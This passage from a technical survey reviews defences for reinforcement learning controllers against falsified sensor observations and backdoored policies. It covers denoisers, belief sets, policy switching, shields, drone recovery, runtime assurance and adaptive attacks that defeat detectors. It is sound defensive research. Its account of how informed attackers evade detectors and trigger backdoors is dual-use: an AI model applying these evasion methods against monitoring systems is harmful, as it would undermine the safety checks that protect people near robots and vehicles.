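where ô_adv is the altered observation and den is the denoiser. An error of 0.05 radians that leaves the motor commands unchanged adds nothing to this penalty. Training adjusts the denoiser, while the policy's weights stay fixed.

To learn this repair, the denoiser needs pairs of altered and true observations. Attacking a real robot to collect them would make it fall repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues instead recorded undisturbed runs and altered the recordings afterwards. They recorded 10,000 runs for three of the machines and 20,000 for the other two, with 1,000 steps in each run. They used two attacks that can work on recordings. The *opposite attack* picks the permitted observation that moves the policy's action furthest from its normal choice. The *Q-function attack* picks the one that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The tests also included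 two attacks absent from the training data. One was an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and the other used a planner to steer the machine through a series of bad actions.

Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold to miss almost no altered observations, and then to give the best balance of precision and recall. The detectors missed fewer than 4% of altered observations, and their accuracy on clean runs was at least 95%. At 95%, a 1,000-step run has about 50 false alarms, which is tolerable only because the agent responds to an alarm by just replacing the observation. With no attacker, the ten defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their normal return.

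The defence worked very well on HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. The policy was trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, and the attacker could change each reading by up to 0.15. The opposite attack cut the undefended policy's return from roughly 9,800 to 1,770. With the defence, the return was 8,946 under attack and 8,935 with no attack, so nearly all of the remaining loss came from the defence's own errors rather than the attack.

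On Ant, a four-legged robot, the defence was much less successful against the Q-function attack. For a policy trained by proximal policy optimisation, the defence raised the return under this attack from −157 to 1,042, less than a fifth of the 5,538 that the defended policy earned with no attacker. Against the other three attacks, the same defended policy earned between 4,574 and 5,497. The denoiser had trained on the Q-function attack, so the failure can't be explained by the denoiser not having seen the attack before.

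A small average error in the estimate does not guarantee a good return. Under the opposite attack, the denoiser's average error was about 0.02 per reading on Ant and about 0.05 on HalfCheetah. Ant has 111 readings, though, and an average over so many can hide a large error in the few that matter at a given moment. Xiong and colleagues prove that the loss in value is at most

β · max ‖den(ô_adv) − o‖₂,

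where the maximum covers every true observation and every permitted alteration of it. The constant β includes the very large factor from the bound by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, so the formula gives no useful number for a real machine. It does show why the worst repair matters more than the typical one.

### Errors that build up

Both systems estimate the current observation from earlier ones, which the attacker may also have altered. Lin and colleagues feed their network every received frame, including those that raised an alarm. They argue that changes designed to fool the policy should have little effect on a different network with a different task. Their results support this for static attackers. When they attacked 200 frames in a row, the distance between the two sets of action probabilities still clearly marked the period under attack.

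The argument fails if the attacker targets the forecasting network. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther et al., 2026) found that small image changes could make such networks start from a false state or mispredict the effects of actions. Many of these networks use an encoder to compress each frame into an internal code before predicting what comes next. If an altered frame gets the same code as a different state, the rest of the network cannot distinguish the two, however robust it is. Training the encoder against attacks significantly improved robustness.

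An agent can avoid storing altered observations by storing its own estimates instead. But then each mistake affects the next estimate. Suppose every step multiplies the old error by k and adds 0.01. With k = 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.05. With k = 1.2, it reaches 0.26 after ten steps and 1.9 after twenty. Using the received observation at every step helps keep k low, because an observation that is at most ε from the truth limits how far the estimate can reasonably drift.

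Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, designed a denoiser around this problem. DMBP stands for diffusion model-based predictor. A *diffusion model* is a network that learns to remove random noise from data in a series of small steps. DMBP has no detector and runs at every time step:

1. It takes the received observation, the agent's previous action and its own estimates of earlier observations.
2. It removes noise from the received observation in several passes.
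3. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results.
4. The policy acts on the average, which also joins the stored history.

A diffusion model would normally learn with the true history as its input, which it doesn't have in use. Yang and Xu instead train DMBP over stretches of M steps. If n is the noise actually added and n̂ is the network's estimate of it, the loss is

L = ‖n̂ₜ − nₜ‖² + Σ ‖n̂ₘ − nₘ‖²,

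where the sum runs over the M − 1 steps after t. For the first term, the network sees the true history. For the rest, the history includes its own earlier estimates, so training penalises mistakes that cause later ones. With M = 1 the sum disappears and the loss is the usual one. In a test on Hopper, a one-legged hopping machine, errors then built up severely, and further training made this worse. With M at 6 or more, performance was much better and changed little as M increased.

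*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that a simple use of DMBP performs poorly unless the true initial state is known. DMBP also needs the number of denoising passes set by hand for each type and size of noise, which is difficult when an attacker chooses both. The 2025 method adds a forecasting module that estimates any steady offset in the readings and subtracts it before DMBP removes the remaining noise. A steady offset is a natural model of a slipped sensor, but an attacker can change the offset at every step.

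### True states the model has never seen

A denoiser learns from recordings, so it can only restore an observation to a state similar to those in the recordings. Yang and Xu's results suggest how much this matters. They tested DMBP with policies trained entirely on recorded data, some from an expert controller and some from the more varied attempts of a controller that was still learning. The table gives scores for one such policy, trained with the Diffusion-QL algorithm, on a scale where 100 matches an expert. The noise is random, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

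| Machine and recordings | No noise | Noise, policy alone | Noise, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 |
| HalfCheetah, learner | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 |
| Hopper, learner | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 |
| Walker2d, expert | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 |
| Walker2d, learner | 93.1 | 59.6 | 92.6 |

DMBP restored at least nine tenths of the normal score, within rounding, on all three machines when trained on a learner's recordings, but less than half on HalfCheetah and just over half on Hopper when trained on an expert's. This may be because an expert rarely stumbles, so DMBP had few examples to draw on when noise made the machine stumble. The policies may also contribute to the difference, since each learned from the same recordings as its denoiser, and a fast expert gait may tolerate less error.

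The training data that Xiong and colleagues used has a similar gap. They altered observations from undisturbed runs, so the true states are all from normal walking or running. If an attack succeeds and the machine starts to fall, the denoiser has to estimate a true state unlike any it trained on.

In such a state the detector and the denoiser can fail together. If a shove sets off a false alarm, the denoiser may change accurate readings of a fall into readings that resemble normal walking, and the policy keeps choosing walking actions while the robot falls. Recording games with random actions, as Lin and colleagues did, is an easy partial remedy because it adds unusual true states to the training data. A robotics engineer could do much the same in simulation with random pushes.

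*ADG* (2025), a method for recovering corrupted training data, points out that DMBP assumes the training recordings are clean and only handles changes made after training.

DMBP has also been tested much more thoroughly against noise than against attacks. Yang and Xu's attacker tries 20 random alterations within the limit and keeps the one that, after denoising, changes the action most or leads to the lowest estimated value. This is a far weaker search than following the gradient. Even so, with the Hopper policy trained on a learner's recordings, the defended score was 94.9 under random changes of up to 0.10 per reading but 38.3 when the attacker chose the alteration that changed the action most. Another policy, trained on the same recordings by conservative Q-learning and defended by the same DMBP network, scored 88.9 under the same attack. The score therefore depends both on the errors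 left after denoising and on how strongly the policy reacts to them.

If an alarm points to one sensor, the agent can discard that reading and rebuild it from the others. DMBP does this by filling in the missing values with pure noise, then gradually making them consistent with the remaining readings. When Yang and Xu hid between one and five of the 11 or 17 readings, policies trained on a learner's recordings lost little of their score. This method would suit the false knee reading well, but it depends on the other readings being accurate, and in the standard threat model the attacker can change all of them at once.

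### Several possible true states

Sometimes the evidence fits more than one true state, and the best action differs between them. Suppose the robot can't tell whether its foot has touched the ground. The table gives illustrative action values.

| Action | Foot in the air | Foot on the ground | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the leg forward | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Push down with the leg | 20 | 100 | 20 |
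| Lower the body and widen the stance | 90 | 92 | 90 |

If there is an 80% chance that the foot is in the air, an agent that acts on its single best guess swings its leg and risks the 5. Weighting both states by their probabilities gives 81 for swinging the leg and about 90 for widening the stance, so the wider stance is better. Averaging the possible observations before choosing can be worse than acting on the best guess, because a foot halfway between the two positions may match neither state. DMBP's average of 50 results has this weakness whenever the results fall into two separate groups.

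*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, by Sun and Zheng, keeps a set of possible true states and chooses the action with the best worst case:

a = argmax over a of [min over s in M of Q(s, a)],

where M is the set. In the example, the robot widens its stance. It would do so even if the foot were 95% likely to be in the air, although swinging the leg is then better on average (95 against 90). This caution makes sense against an attacker, who can make the unlikely state happen on purpose or wait until it does.

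Sun and Zheng update the set in two stages. After each action, the agent works out every state it could have reached from the states in M. When the next observation arrives, it keeps only those within ε of the observation. In the knee angle example, with a budget of ε = 0.03, a first reading of 0.50 means the angle is between 0.47 and 0.53. If the next movement bends the knee by 0.04 to 0.06, the angle must then be between 0.51 and 0.59. A second reading of 0.60 means the angle is also between 0.57 and 0.63, which narrows the range to 0.57 to 0.59.

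This update keeps errors from building up. If the attacker keeps to the budget and the agent's model of the robot is right, the set always contains the true state, even if every observation from the start has been false. The set can also serve as a detector, because it becomes empty only if the attacker has exceeded the budget or the model is wrong. A second reading of 0.65, for example, would leave no possible angle. Sun and Zheng leave open how much an attacker could gain by choosing observations that manipulate the set.

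Research on safety in settings without attackers uses similar sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) tracks every state the agent could be in, given its actions and observations, to keep it from taking unsafe actions.

Computing the exact set is infeasible when observations contain many continuous numbers. For such tasks, Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network that outputs several guesses at the true state, and the agent considers the worst of them. For games played from the screen, a diffusion model produces several cleaned versions of the frame. Neither approximation keeps the guarantee, because the true state may be missing from the guesses. The agent also trains with the same cautious rule, starting from an ordinary trained policy, so this method changes both the policy and its input.

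They tested the parts separately. In one task, the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb in a small world, and the attacker can make one position look like another. An agent that was only cautious, over the whole range allowed by the attack budget, scored −71, an ordinary policy acting on one estimated state scored 46, and the full method scored 176. In Pong, under an attack trained by reinforcement learning, the agent that was only cautious scored −21, the worst possible result, while an ordinary policy acting on one cleaned frame scored 18.8 and the full method scored 19.3. These are averages of only ten episodes, and the score of 46 varied widely, but the differences within each task are large enough to be convincing.

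Cleaning was almost enough in Pong because small changes to individual pixels produce frames the game would never show, so the diffusion model can detect and remove the changes. In the gold-and-bomb world, an altered position usually looks like an ordinary one, so the agent also needs its history and some caution. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences such as DMBP and the diffusion version of Sun and Zheng's method looked strong largely because the usual attacks barely change what an image shows.

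We don't know how often the agent needs this caution. If Li and colleagues are right that the altered observation usually calls for the same action as the true state, the agent's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate in most states. The policy network only has to handle it correctly, which would help explain why a denoiser whose average error was a third of the attacker's budget worked so well on HalfCheetah. The uncertain footstep in the table above would be an exception.

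### Waiting for an alarm or estimating at every step

The methods of Lin et al. and Xiong et al. use an estimate only after an alarm, while Sun and Zheng's method and DMBP process every observation. Estimating at every step removes the need for a detection threshold and the risk that a detector misses an attack. But the agent then acts on an estimate even when the observation is clean. If each unnecessary replacement loses 0.1 points, as assumed earlier, replacing every observation in 1,000 clean steps loses 100 points, whereas using a detector with a 1% false-positive rate loses one point on average.

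In Sun and Zheng's Freeway experiments, an ordinary agent scored 34 without an attacker and 0 under every attack they tried. With the two versions of their diffusion method, the agent scored 28.8 and 31.2 without an attacker, and at least 28.3 under every attack. The defence lowered the score without an attacker by 8 to 15%, though some of that loss may come from the cautious policy and not from the estimates. Whether the protection is worth that loss depends on how often attacks happen. Yang and Xu's main results don't include DMBP's score on clean observations, so we can't make the same comparison for walking machines from them.

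The agent also needs the estimate before it has to act. Sun and Zheng acknowledge that their diffusion model is slow, and one of the two versions of their method uses a distilled model that needs fewer passes. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combines simpler repairs. It adds a little random noise to the observation, reconstructs it with an autoencoder, projects it onto the main directions in which normal observations vary, and gives the policy a combination of the results. An engineer could also put a detector in front of DMBP, so that clean observations usually reach the policy unchanged. This would save computing time on average, but the robot would still have to finish the whole calculation within a fiftieth of a second whenever the detector flagged an observation.

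## Can the agent switch policy, stop or call for help?

An agent that acts on an estimate of the true observation still uses its usual policy. This works while the estimate is good and the policy can handle the situation, but both conditions may fail after a successful attack. For example, a policy trained only on steady walking may choose bad actions once the robot is tipping over, even with perfect readings. The agent can instead hand control to a second policy, a planner that tests actions in simulation, a routine that stops the machine, or a person.

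### Switching when rewards disappoint

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, designed a switching system for agents that keep learning while an attacker comes and goes. They call it the meta-learned advantage hierarchy, or MLAH. It has one policy for normal conditions, another for attacks, and a third network, the *master*, that decides which of the two acts. The master never sees the observation. It sees only the advantage, the gap between the return a policy expected and the return it seems to be getting. In its simplest form this is

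A = r + γV(o′) − V(o),

where r is the reward, o and o′ are the observations before and after the action, and V is the policy's own estimate of value.

Suppose the robot again earns one point per step and γ is 0.99, so steady walking is worth 100. While it walks normally, A is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. If it stumbles into a position worth only 40, A is 1 + 39.6 − 100 = −59.4. The master receives one such number for each policy, and it can average over several recent steps. Learning and switching then go on together:

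1. At each step, the master picks a policy from the two advantages.
2. That policy chooses an action from the received observation.
3. After a batch of steps, each policy learns from the steps on which it acted.
4. The master learns from all the steps.

An engineer can train the normal policy beforehand, but the attack policy usually has to start untrained because nobody knows what the attacker will do.

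Separate learning is the main attraction. A single policy that learns through both conditions has to treat true and false observations alike, and may end up with a compromise that suits neither. Havens and colleagues express the damage as a bias in the value estimate. Let V₀ be the value with no attacker and V₁ the lower value under constant attack. Let m be the probability that a normal step follows a normal one, and n the probability that a normal step follows an attacked one. In the long run, the attacker alters a share (1 − m)/(1 − m + n) of all steps, so the single policy's estimate falls short of V₀ by

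(V₀ − V₁) · (1 − m)/(1 − m + n).

In a switched pair, the normal policy acts only under normal conditions, and the next step is then under attack with probability 1 − m. Its estimate falls short by

(V₀ − V₁) · (1 − m).

With m = 0.9 and n = 0.5, the attacker alters one step in six. The bias is 0.167 times the value gap for the single policy and 0.1 times the gap for the switched policy. If V₀ is 100 and V₁ is 40, the single policy's estimate is 90 and the switched policy's is 94.

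This result assumes that the master always identifies the condition correctly. It also covers only the next step. Two steps after a normal step, the chance of an attack has risen from 0.1 to 0.14, and after five it is almost 0.167. An agent that cares about the next hundred steps therefore gains much less from switching than the formula implies. Switching helps more when attacks are long. If the attacker is active for 5,000 steps and then absent for 10,000, a normal step is a good sign that the next hundred will be normal too. If m equals n, an attack on one step gives no information about the next, and the two formulas agree.

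In the experiments, the attacker added random errors to the observations, not errors calculated to fool the policy, though some were large enough to span the whole range of states. Havens and colleagues first replaced the master with an oracle that always knew whether an attack was under way. In one comparison, with m at 0.995 and n at 0.005, an agent that never met an attacker scored about 1. While learning under attack, the single policy scored 0.24 and the switched pair 0.55. The benefit was clearest in tests with the attacker absent, where the single policy scored 0.47 and the switched pair 0.99, so attacks no longer ruined the agent's behaviour between them.

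Switching did not always help during an attack. On the one-legged Hopper, the single policy did better under attack than the switched pair, even though the pair had the oracle. The pair earned much more when there was no attack.

A learned master also worked on a simple balancing task. It started with two untrained policies and learned to use one during attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions. This shows that the advantage can be enough to recognise an attack, but the conditions were easy because each attack lasted 5,000 steps, so the master did not need to react quickly.

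MLAH can't react quickly, because the master can respond only after the agent has received a disappointing reward, as Havens and colleagues acknowledge. For a robot standing on one leg, the first such reward may come as the robot falls. MLAH also needs a reward that the attacker can't alter. Many agents receive no reward after training, and those that do may calculate it from their own sensors. A walking robot's reward depends on its speed, so an attacker who can falsify the velocity reading may be able to falsify the reward as well.

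### Shields against dangerous states

A *shield* replaces the policy's action when the machine is in a dangerous state, ideally before anything has gone wrong. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built one from a classifier and an auxiliary policy. (Xiong's later denoiser for walking machines appears in the previous section.) They needed neither the original policy's weights nor a model of the machine's dynamics, only the ability to run many simulations:

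1. Define safety as a number that is positive when the machine is safe. For a humanoid, this is the height of its body above a minimum. The score for a run is the lowest value it reaches.
2. Search for small changes of state, near those of a normal run, that make the original policy fail. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next change to try.
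3. Train a classifier on the results. All the states in a safe run count as safe, and all those that follow the change in a failed run count as dangerous.
4. Train the auxiliary policy by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching states that the classifier considers safe and for keeping the safety score high.
5. In use, let the auxiliary policy act whenever the classifier labels the current state dangerous. Otherwise, let the original policy act.

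The auxiliary policy does not optimize for speed or efficiency, so the agent still depends on the original policy to perform well. Across all the benchmarks, the shield raised or lowered the average return by only about 6%.

Xiong and colleagues tested twenty combinations of task and policy, and the shield prevented between 82.6% and 100% of the failures. It prevented all of them on a pendulum, a helicopter and two lines of cars, 96.4% on a simulated F-16 fighter, and 91.9% on a humanoid. The lowest figure was for one of five policies for the four-legged Ant. No policy could have prevented some of the failures, because a robot with enough forward momentum will fall whatever it does, so a handover has to happen before that point.

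In a second, harder test, Xiong and colleagues ran the search again against the shielded policy. It found 97% fewer dangerous states for the F-16 but only 23% fewer for the humanoid. The humanoid's shield therefore prevented most of the failures that the search had found with the original policy, but the shielded policy had many weaknesses of its own.

These success rates measure protection against changes to the real state, not against false readings. The attacks moved a joint or the aircraft slightly, as a bump or turbulence might, and the classifier and both policies received accurate readings of the result. With false readings, the classifier may label a dangerous state safe and leave the original policy in charge. It may also switch to the auxiliary policy when the state is safe.

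A shield might still be useful after a false reading has caused harm. If the attacker then leaves the sensors alone, as in the earlier knee example, the robot has accurate readings of a real stumble, and the auxiliary policy was trained on that kind of problem.

### Planning around a backdoor

If the attacker sabotaged the policy during training, the agent may need another source of actions even when its readings are accurate. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the policy's suspect actions with a planner's choices. Its main experiments use the backdoors described earlier in which an opponent's moves are the trigger.

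The work begins before the agent goes into service. A Monte Carlo tree search explores sequences of opponent moves in a simulator, spending most of its effort on the sequences that hurt the agent most. When it finds a trigger, it records the moves and a region around each one, which contains every move closer to it than to any other the search tried at that point. The agent then uses these regions at each step:

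1. Check whether the opponent's latest move lies in a recorded region.
2. If not, follow the usual policy.
3. If so, simulate many short futures from the current state, starting with the policy's own action and random variations on it.
4. Take the first action that leads to the highest estimated return.

In a race between simulated humanoids where the opponent used the trigger, the backdoored agent won 34.7% of the time without the planner and 53.3% with it. An agent with no backdoor won 47.0%, so the planner seems to have improved the agent's general play as well as countering the backdoor. Giving the agent with no backdoor the same planner would make the comparison fairer.

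In the same race between four-legged Ants, the planner reached only 31.3%. An earlier method, PolicyCleanse, reached 40.3%, but it retrains the policy and so needs access to its weights. In Pong, where the trigger was a small patch on the screen, the planner raised the score from 0.03 to 0.95, compared with a normal score of 1.00.

Planning is slow. Each replacement action for the humanoid requires simulating 500 four-step futures, or 2,000 steps. Chen and colleagues timed a much smaller planner, for a mobile phone network, that needs only 50 simulated steps. It took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for the network but too slow for a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds. Planning also doesn't start if the earlier search missed the trigger, and rare triggers are the hardest to find.

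The simulations have to start from the true state. They do when the trigger is an opponent's real movement, because the agent's readings are correct. If an attacker has falsified the readings, every simulation starts from the wrong state, and the planner may choose the best action for that state instead of the true one.

### Changing policy between episodes

An agent can also change policy without ever deciding whether a particular observation is false. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, gave their agents five policies each and let them find out by experience which one worked. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a policy at random according to a set of weights ω, and keeps it until the end. It then updates the weights from the episode's return R:

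R̂(π) = R/ω(π) for the policy it used, and 0 for the others,

ω_new(π) ∝ exp(η · sum of all R̂(π) so far).

A policy with a weight of 0.1 gets credit for ten times its return whenever the agent uses it, which makes up for the nine episodes in ten when it gets no credit. The constant η sets how quickly the weights change. This is a standard method for choosing among slot machines whose payouts an opponent may alter.

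Its guarantee is modest for a machine that has to perform well soon. With K policies and T episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, the average return is at most

2H · √(K log K / T)

below that of the best policy in the set. For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments, the agent found its best policy within 800 episodes. If a walking robot's episodes lasted 20 seconds, that would take almost four and a half hours.

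To make the five policies differ in useful ways, Liu and colleagues train each new policy together with an attacker, looking for a pair in which the new policy beats the best existing one by as much as possible. Each addition should then handle some attack that the others handle badly. They prove that in one example with only two states and two actions, a set that covers every attacker well must contain at least 2ᴴ policies, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For episodes of 20 steps, that is over a million. On their walking and running machines, however, two or three policies were enough to do better than the alternatives.

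Liu and colleagues compared their method with three single robust policies on four simulated robots, with no attacker and under four attacks. Another method scored higher in only one case. On the two-legged Walker2d, their agent averaged 6,319 points with no attacker and 5,803 under the strongest attack, while WocaR-PPO, one of the three single policies, averaged 4,156 and 2,722. Training their agent took about twice as long as training two of the other methods.

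This is good evidence for keeping several policies when an attack lasts through many episodes and the machine can survive failing in some of them. However, the agent can't correct a bad choice of policy during an episode, and it needs to find out its true return at the end of each one.

### A fallback that reads the same sensor

A fallback policy that uses a false knee reading has the same wrong information as the policy it replaced. The attack policy in MLAH has this problem, and so would a shield's auxiliary policy if an attacker falsified its readings. A car that pulls into the emergency lane after an alarm, as Pintor and colleagues propose, would have it too, because it needs its sensors to check whether the lane is free.

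Using a different policy gives some protection by itself, because a change that fools one policy may not fool another. Xiong and colleagues found that only 13% of the state changes that made one Hopper policy fail also made a differently trained policy fail. This is encouraging against a static attacker, who has no reason to prepare for the fallback, but much less so against an attacker who knows the fallback and can look for a reading that fools it.

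The fallback is more reliable if it was trained against false readings, as Liu and colleagues' policies were. It can also use sensors that the attacker hasn't reached, or take an action that needs no observation. Few real machines can safely act at random, as the coin-flipping agent does in the three-state example, but some can apply a brake.

### Recovery in drones and rovers

Drones and ground robots have several kinds of sensor, so a fallback can often manage without one of them. An attacker can also interfere with these sensors without access to the vehicle's software, by broadcasting false GPS signals, disturbing a gyroscope with sound, or shining false images at the camera that tracks the ground. The errors can be far larger than the perturbations in most of the experiments so far. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) falsified a vehicle's GPS position by up to 50 metres.

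SpecGuard leaves the vehicle's ordinary controller in place and adds a second one for use during attacks:

1. A detector raises an alarm, and a separate diagnosis identifies the false sensor.
2. The system discards that sensor and rebuilds the missing values from the other sensors and from states it stored before the attack.
3. A recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the vehicle from the rebuilt state.
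4. When the detector indicates that the attack is over, the ordinary controller resumes.

A drone can stay in the air after an attack and still break its flight limits. In one test of an earlier recovery method, a drone was flying in a circle when an attacker falsified its GPS position. The drone didn't crash, but it crossed the *geofence*, the boundary of its permitted flight area. In another test, the attacker falsified the gyroscope readings and the drone sank to 15 metres, below its required minimum of 25. With buildings or trees nearby, either deviation could cause a collision.

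Dash and colleagues therefore trained the recovery policy to follow twelve of the vehicle's ordinary operating rules, on matters such as altitude, speed and distance from obstacles. The reward for each rule changes gradually near the limit. A drone that drifts towards a wall starts to lose reward before it gets too close, so the policy learns to turn away in time. A policy trained with only a pass or fail for each rule had a violation rate of about 25% even without an attack, while the one trained with gradual rewards broke no rules in the same test.

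The recovery policy then trained against a second network that learned when and how to attack. Training on large false readings would have been impractical because there are too many combinations of error and flight condition. Rebuilding the state first reduces the errors that reach the policy, so it only has to learn to handle small ones.

The test ran SpecGuard and five earlier methods on 1,200 simulated missions each, with sudden, obvious attacks. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle completed its mission and finished within five metres of its destination. SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1% of missions, compared with 37.5% to 46% for the earlier methods. Against gradual attacks designed to avoid detection, SpecGuard succeeded in 90.4%, compared with 17% to 43% for the earlier methods. When SpecGuard failed, the vehicle never collided with anything. For each of the earlier methods,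 more than 80% of failed recoveries under the obvious attacks were collisions.

SpecGuard borrows its technique for rebuilding the state from one of those methods, DeLorean, which succeeded in about 46% of the missions with obvious attacks. SpecGuard's better results therefore can't come from the rebuilt state alone, and most of the improvement probably comes from the new controller. So changing the controller can help even when the agent already has a reasonable estimate of its true state.

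Dash and colleagues also tried leaving the new policy in charge all the time, which removes the need to switch. This version took about 20 hours to train, not 5, because it had to learn normal driving or flying as well as recovery. It also took three times as long to recover from an attack and broke slightly more rules. The specialist fallback was the better choice here, although it depends on the alarm.

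They repeated the test on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 missions each. The success rate was 90% for the drone and 100% for the rover, with no collisions. These are small samples. The sensors and controller were real, but the attack was partly simulated, because in all the experiments the false values entered through the vehicle's software instead of by radio or sound.

SpecGuard's main limit is that it assumes an attack on one sensor at a time. When the attacker falsified the barometer, which measures air pressure to judge height, the drone broke no rules because it could get its height from GPS and the camera that tracks the ground. In the standard model of an adversarial observation, the attacker can alter every reading at once, which would leave only the stored states to rebuild from, and those go out of date quickly. Three copies of the same sensor are less useful than three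 different sensors, because one loud sound or one false radio signal may affect all the copies.

### Backup controllers with a proof

Engineers sometimes pair a complicated controller with a simple backup that they can prove is safe, an approach called *runtime assurance*. The backup can always keep the machine out of danger from any state in a known set, and a monitor switches to the backup just before the machine leaves that set. The complicated controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the proof covers only the backup and the moment of switching.

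Braking gives a simple example. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 30 metres a second, braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres. If the car always brakes when an obstacle is 75 metres ahead, it stops in time, whatever the neural network was about to do. (This ignores the short delay before the brakes act.)

The proof assumes that the car's readings of its speed and the distance to the obstacle are accurate. If an attacker can alter the distance by at most 5 metres and the speed by at most 1 metre a second, the engineer can keep the guarantee by planning for the worst case. The true speed may be 31 metres a second, which requires 80 metres to stop, and the obstacle may be 5 metres closer than the reading, so the car must brake at a reading of 85 metres. If the attacker can alter the distance by 50 metres, the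 car must brake at a reading of 130 metres, and in heavy traffic it would hardly move. A verified backup therefore suits a small perturbation budget, provided that the attacker cannot exceed it.

Proving anything about a walking robot is much harder. Xiong and colleagues chose a learned shield partly because the verified shields of the time did not scale to machines with many moving parts, but their shield has no guarantee. The fallback in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, described earlier, is a compromise that uses statistics from past runs to decide when to switch.

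### Skipping, stopping and calling for help

The simplest responses need no second policy. The agent can skip the suspect observation, repeat its last action, stop, or ask a person to take over. Whether each is safe depends on how quickly the situation changes and whether the machine has a safe place to stop.

| Response | Parked robot | Car at speed | Aircraft in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the observation or repeat the last action | Safe while nothing needs to move | Usually safe for a tenth of a second on a clear road | Often safe for a second or two in level cruise, but not in a dive |
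| Stop | Already stopped | Safe if there is room ahead and following traffic can react | Impossible for an aeroplane; a drone can land if the ground below is suitable |
| Hand over to a person | Safe | Safe if the driver has time to understand the situation | Safe with enough height, too slow near the ground |

Skipping an observation often has the same effect as repeating an action. If a policy has no memory and always gives the same action for the same observation, an agent that reuses its last trusted observation will repeat its last action. A policy with memory may do better because it can continue a movement it has already begun.

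A car at 30 metres a second travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second. If its heading is off by one degree, it drifts only 5 centimetres sideways in that time. In two seconds it travels 60 metres and drifts about a metre, enough to leave its lane. Skipping observations therefore suits a single altered observation or a brief false alarm. If an attacker alters every observation for two seconds, the car has to drive that long without any it can use. A walking robot has even less time, because it may fall if it freezes in mid-stride.

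An agent can brake without using any observations, but it often needs several to stop safely. A car that brakes in its lane may be hit from behind, and one that pulls over has to find a gap in the traffic. Dash and colleagues point out that landing isn't always a safe response for a drone, because it may come down somewhere hazardous or the attacker may capture it. A drone with a false GPS position may also be unable to identify what it is landing on.

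In Xiong and colleagues' F-16 test, a person may have very little time to respond. The aircraft starts at about 1,000 metres, diving at 65 to 73 degrees below the horizontal, and at its initial speed would hit the ground in six to eight seconds. A pilot would have to notice the alarm, work out which instruments to trust and pull out of the dive with enough height left. The shield can act on the same time step as the alarm. In level cruise at 10,000 metres, the same alarm might leave the pilot several minutes, so calling for help would be sensible.

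An automatic response can give a person time to take over. A car could slow down and increase its distance from the vehicle in front while the driver looks up and takes the wheel. As with the robot's graded responses earlier, calling for help should require stronger evidence than slowing down.

The person also needs information from a source other than the sensor giving false readings. A driver can look through the windscreen. A remote operator who sees the drone only as a dot on a map has the same false GPS position as the drone, and may steer it into the obstacle it was avoiding. Someone in the field with a radio, who can see the drone directly, would be more help.

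## What happens when the attacker knows about the defence?

Most of the results so far are for static attackers. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and looks for false observations that do harm in spite of it. Security engineers usually assume an adaptive attacker, because a defence that works only while it is secret fails once someone copies the software or works out the threshold by trial and error. Reinforcement-learning researchers have run few tests against adaptive attackers, and some history from image classification makes their results easier to judge.

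### Informed attacks on image detectors

Many of the ten image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 missed altered images even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. The others failed once the attacker took them into account. The detectors relied on properties that seemed to distinguish altered images from natural ones, but Carlini and Wagner found that altered images need not have these properties. An attacker who knows what a detector measures can look for altered images that it would measure as normal.

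In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry set out how to test defences against informed attackers. In Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's summary of their advice, the tester should aim the attack at the whole defence but keep it as simple as possible. A complicated attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, making the defence look stronger than it is. One simple approach could get past most detectors of the time, including the odds-ratio test that later did badly in Atari games.

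### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why so many claims about detectors turned out to be false. He considers a classifier f that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. From f, he builds a second classifier that always gives a label:

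1. Run f on the received image x̂. If f gives a label, return it.
2. If f rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return its label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so f must label it correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust at half the detector's budget. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

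The new classifier is usually impractical, because searching every nearby image takes far too long with a large network. But it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, limits robust image classification, so a highly robust classifier would be surprising even if it were slow.

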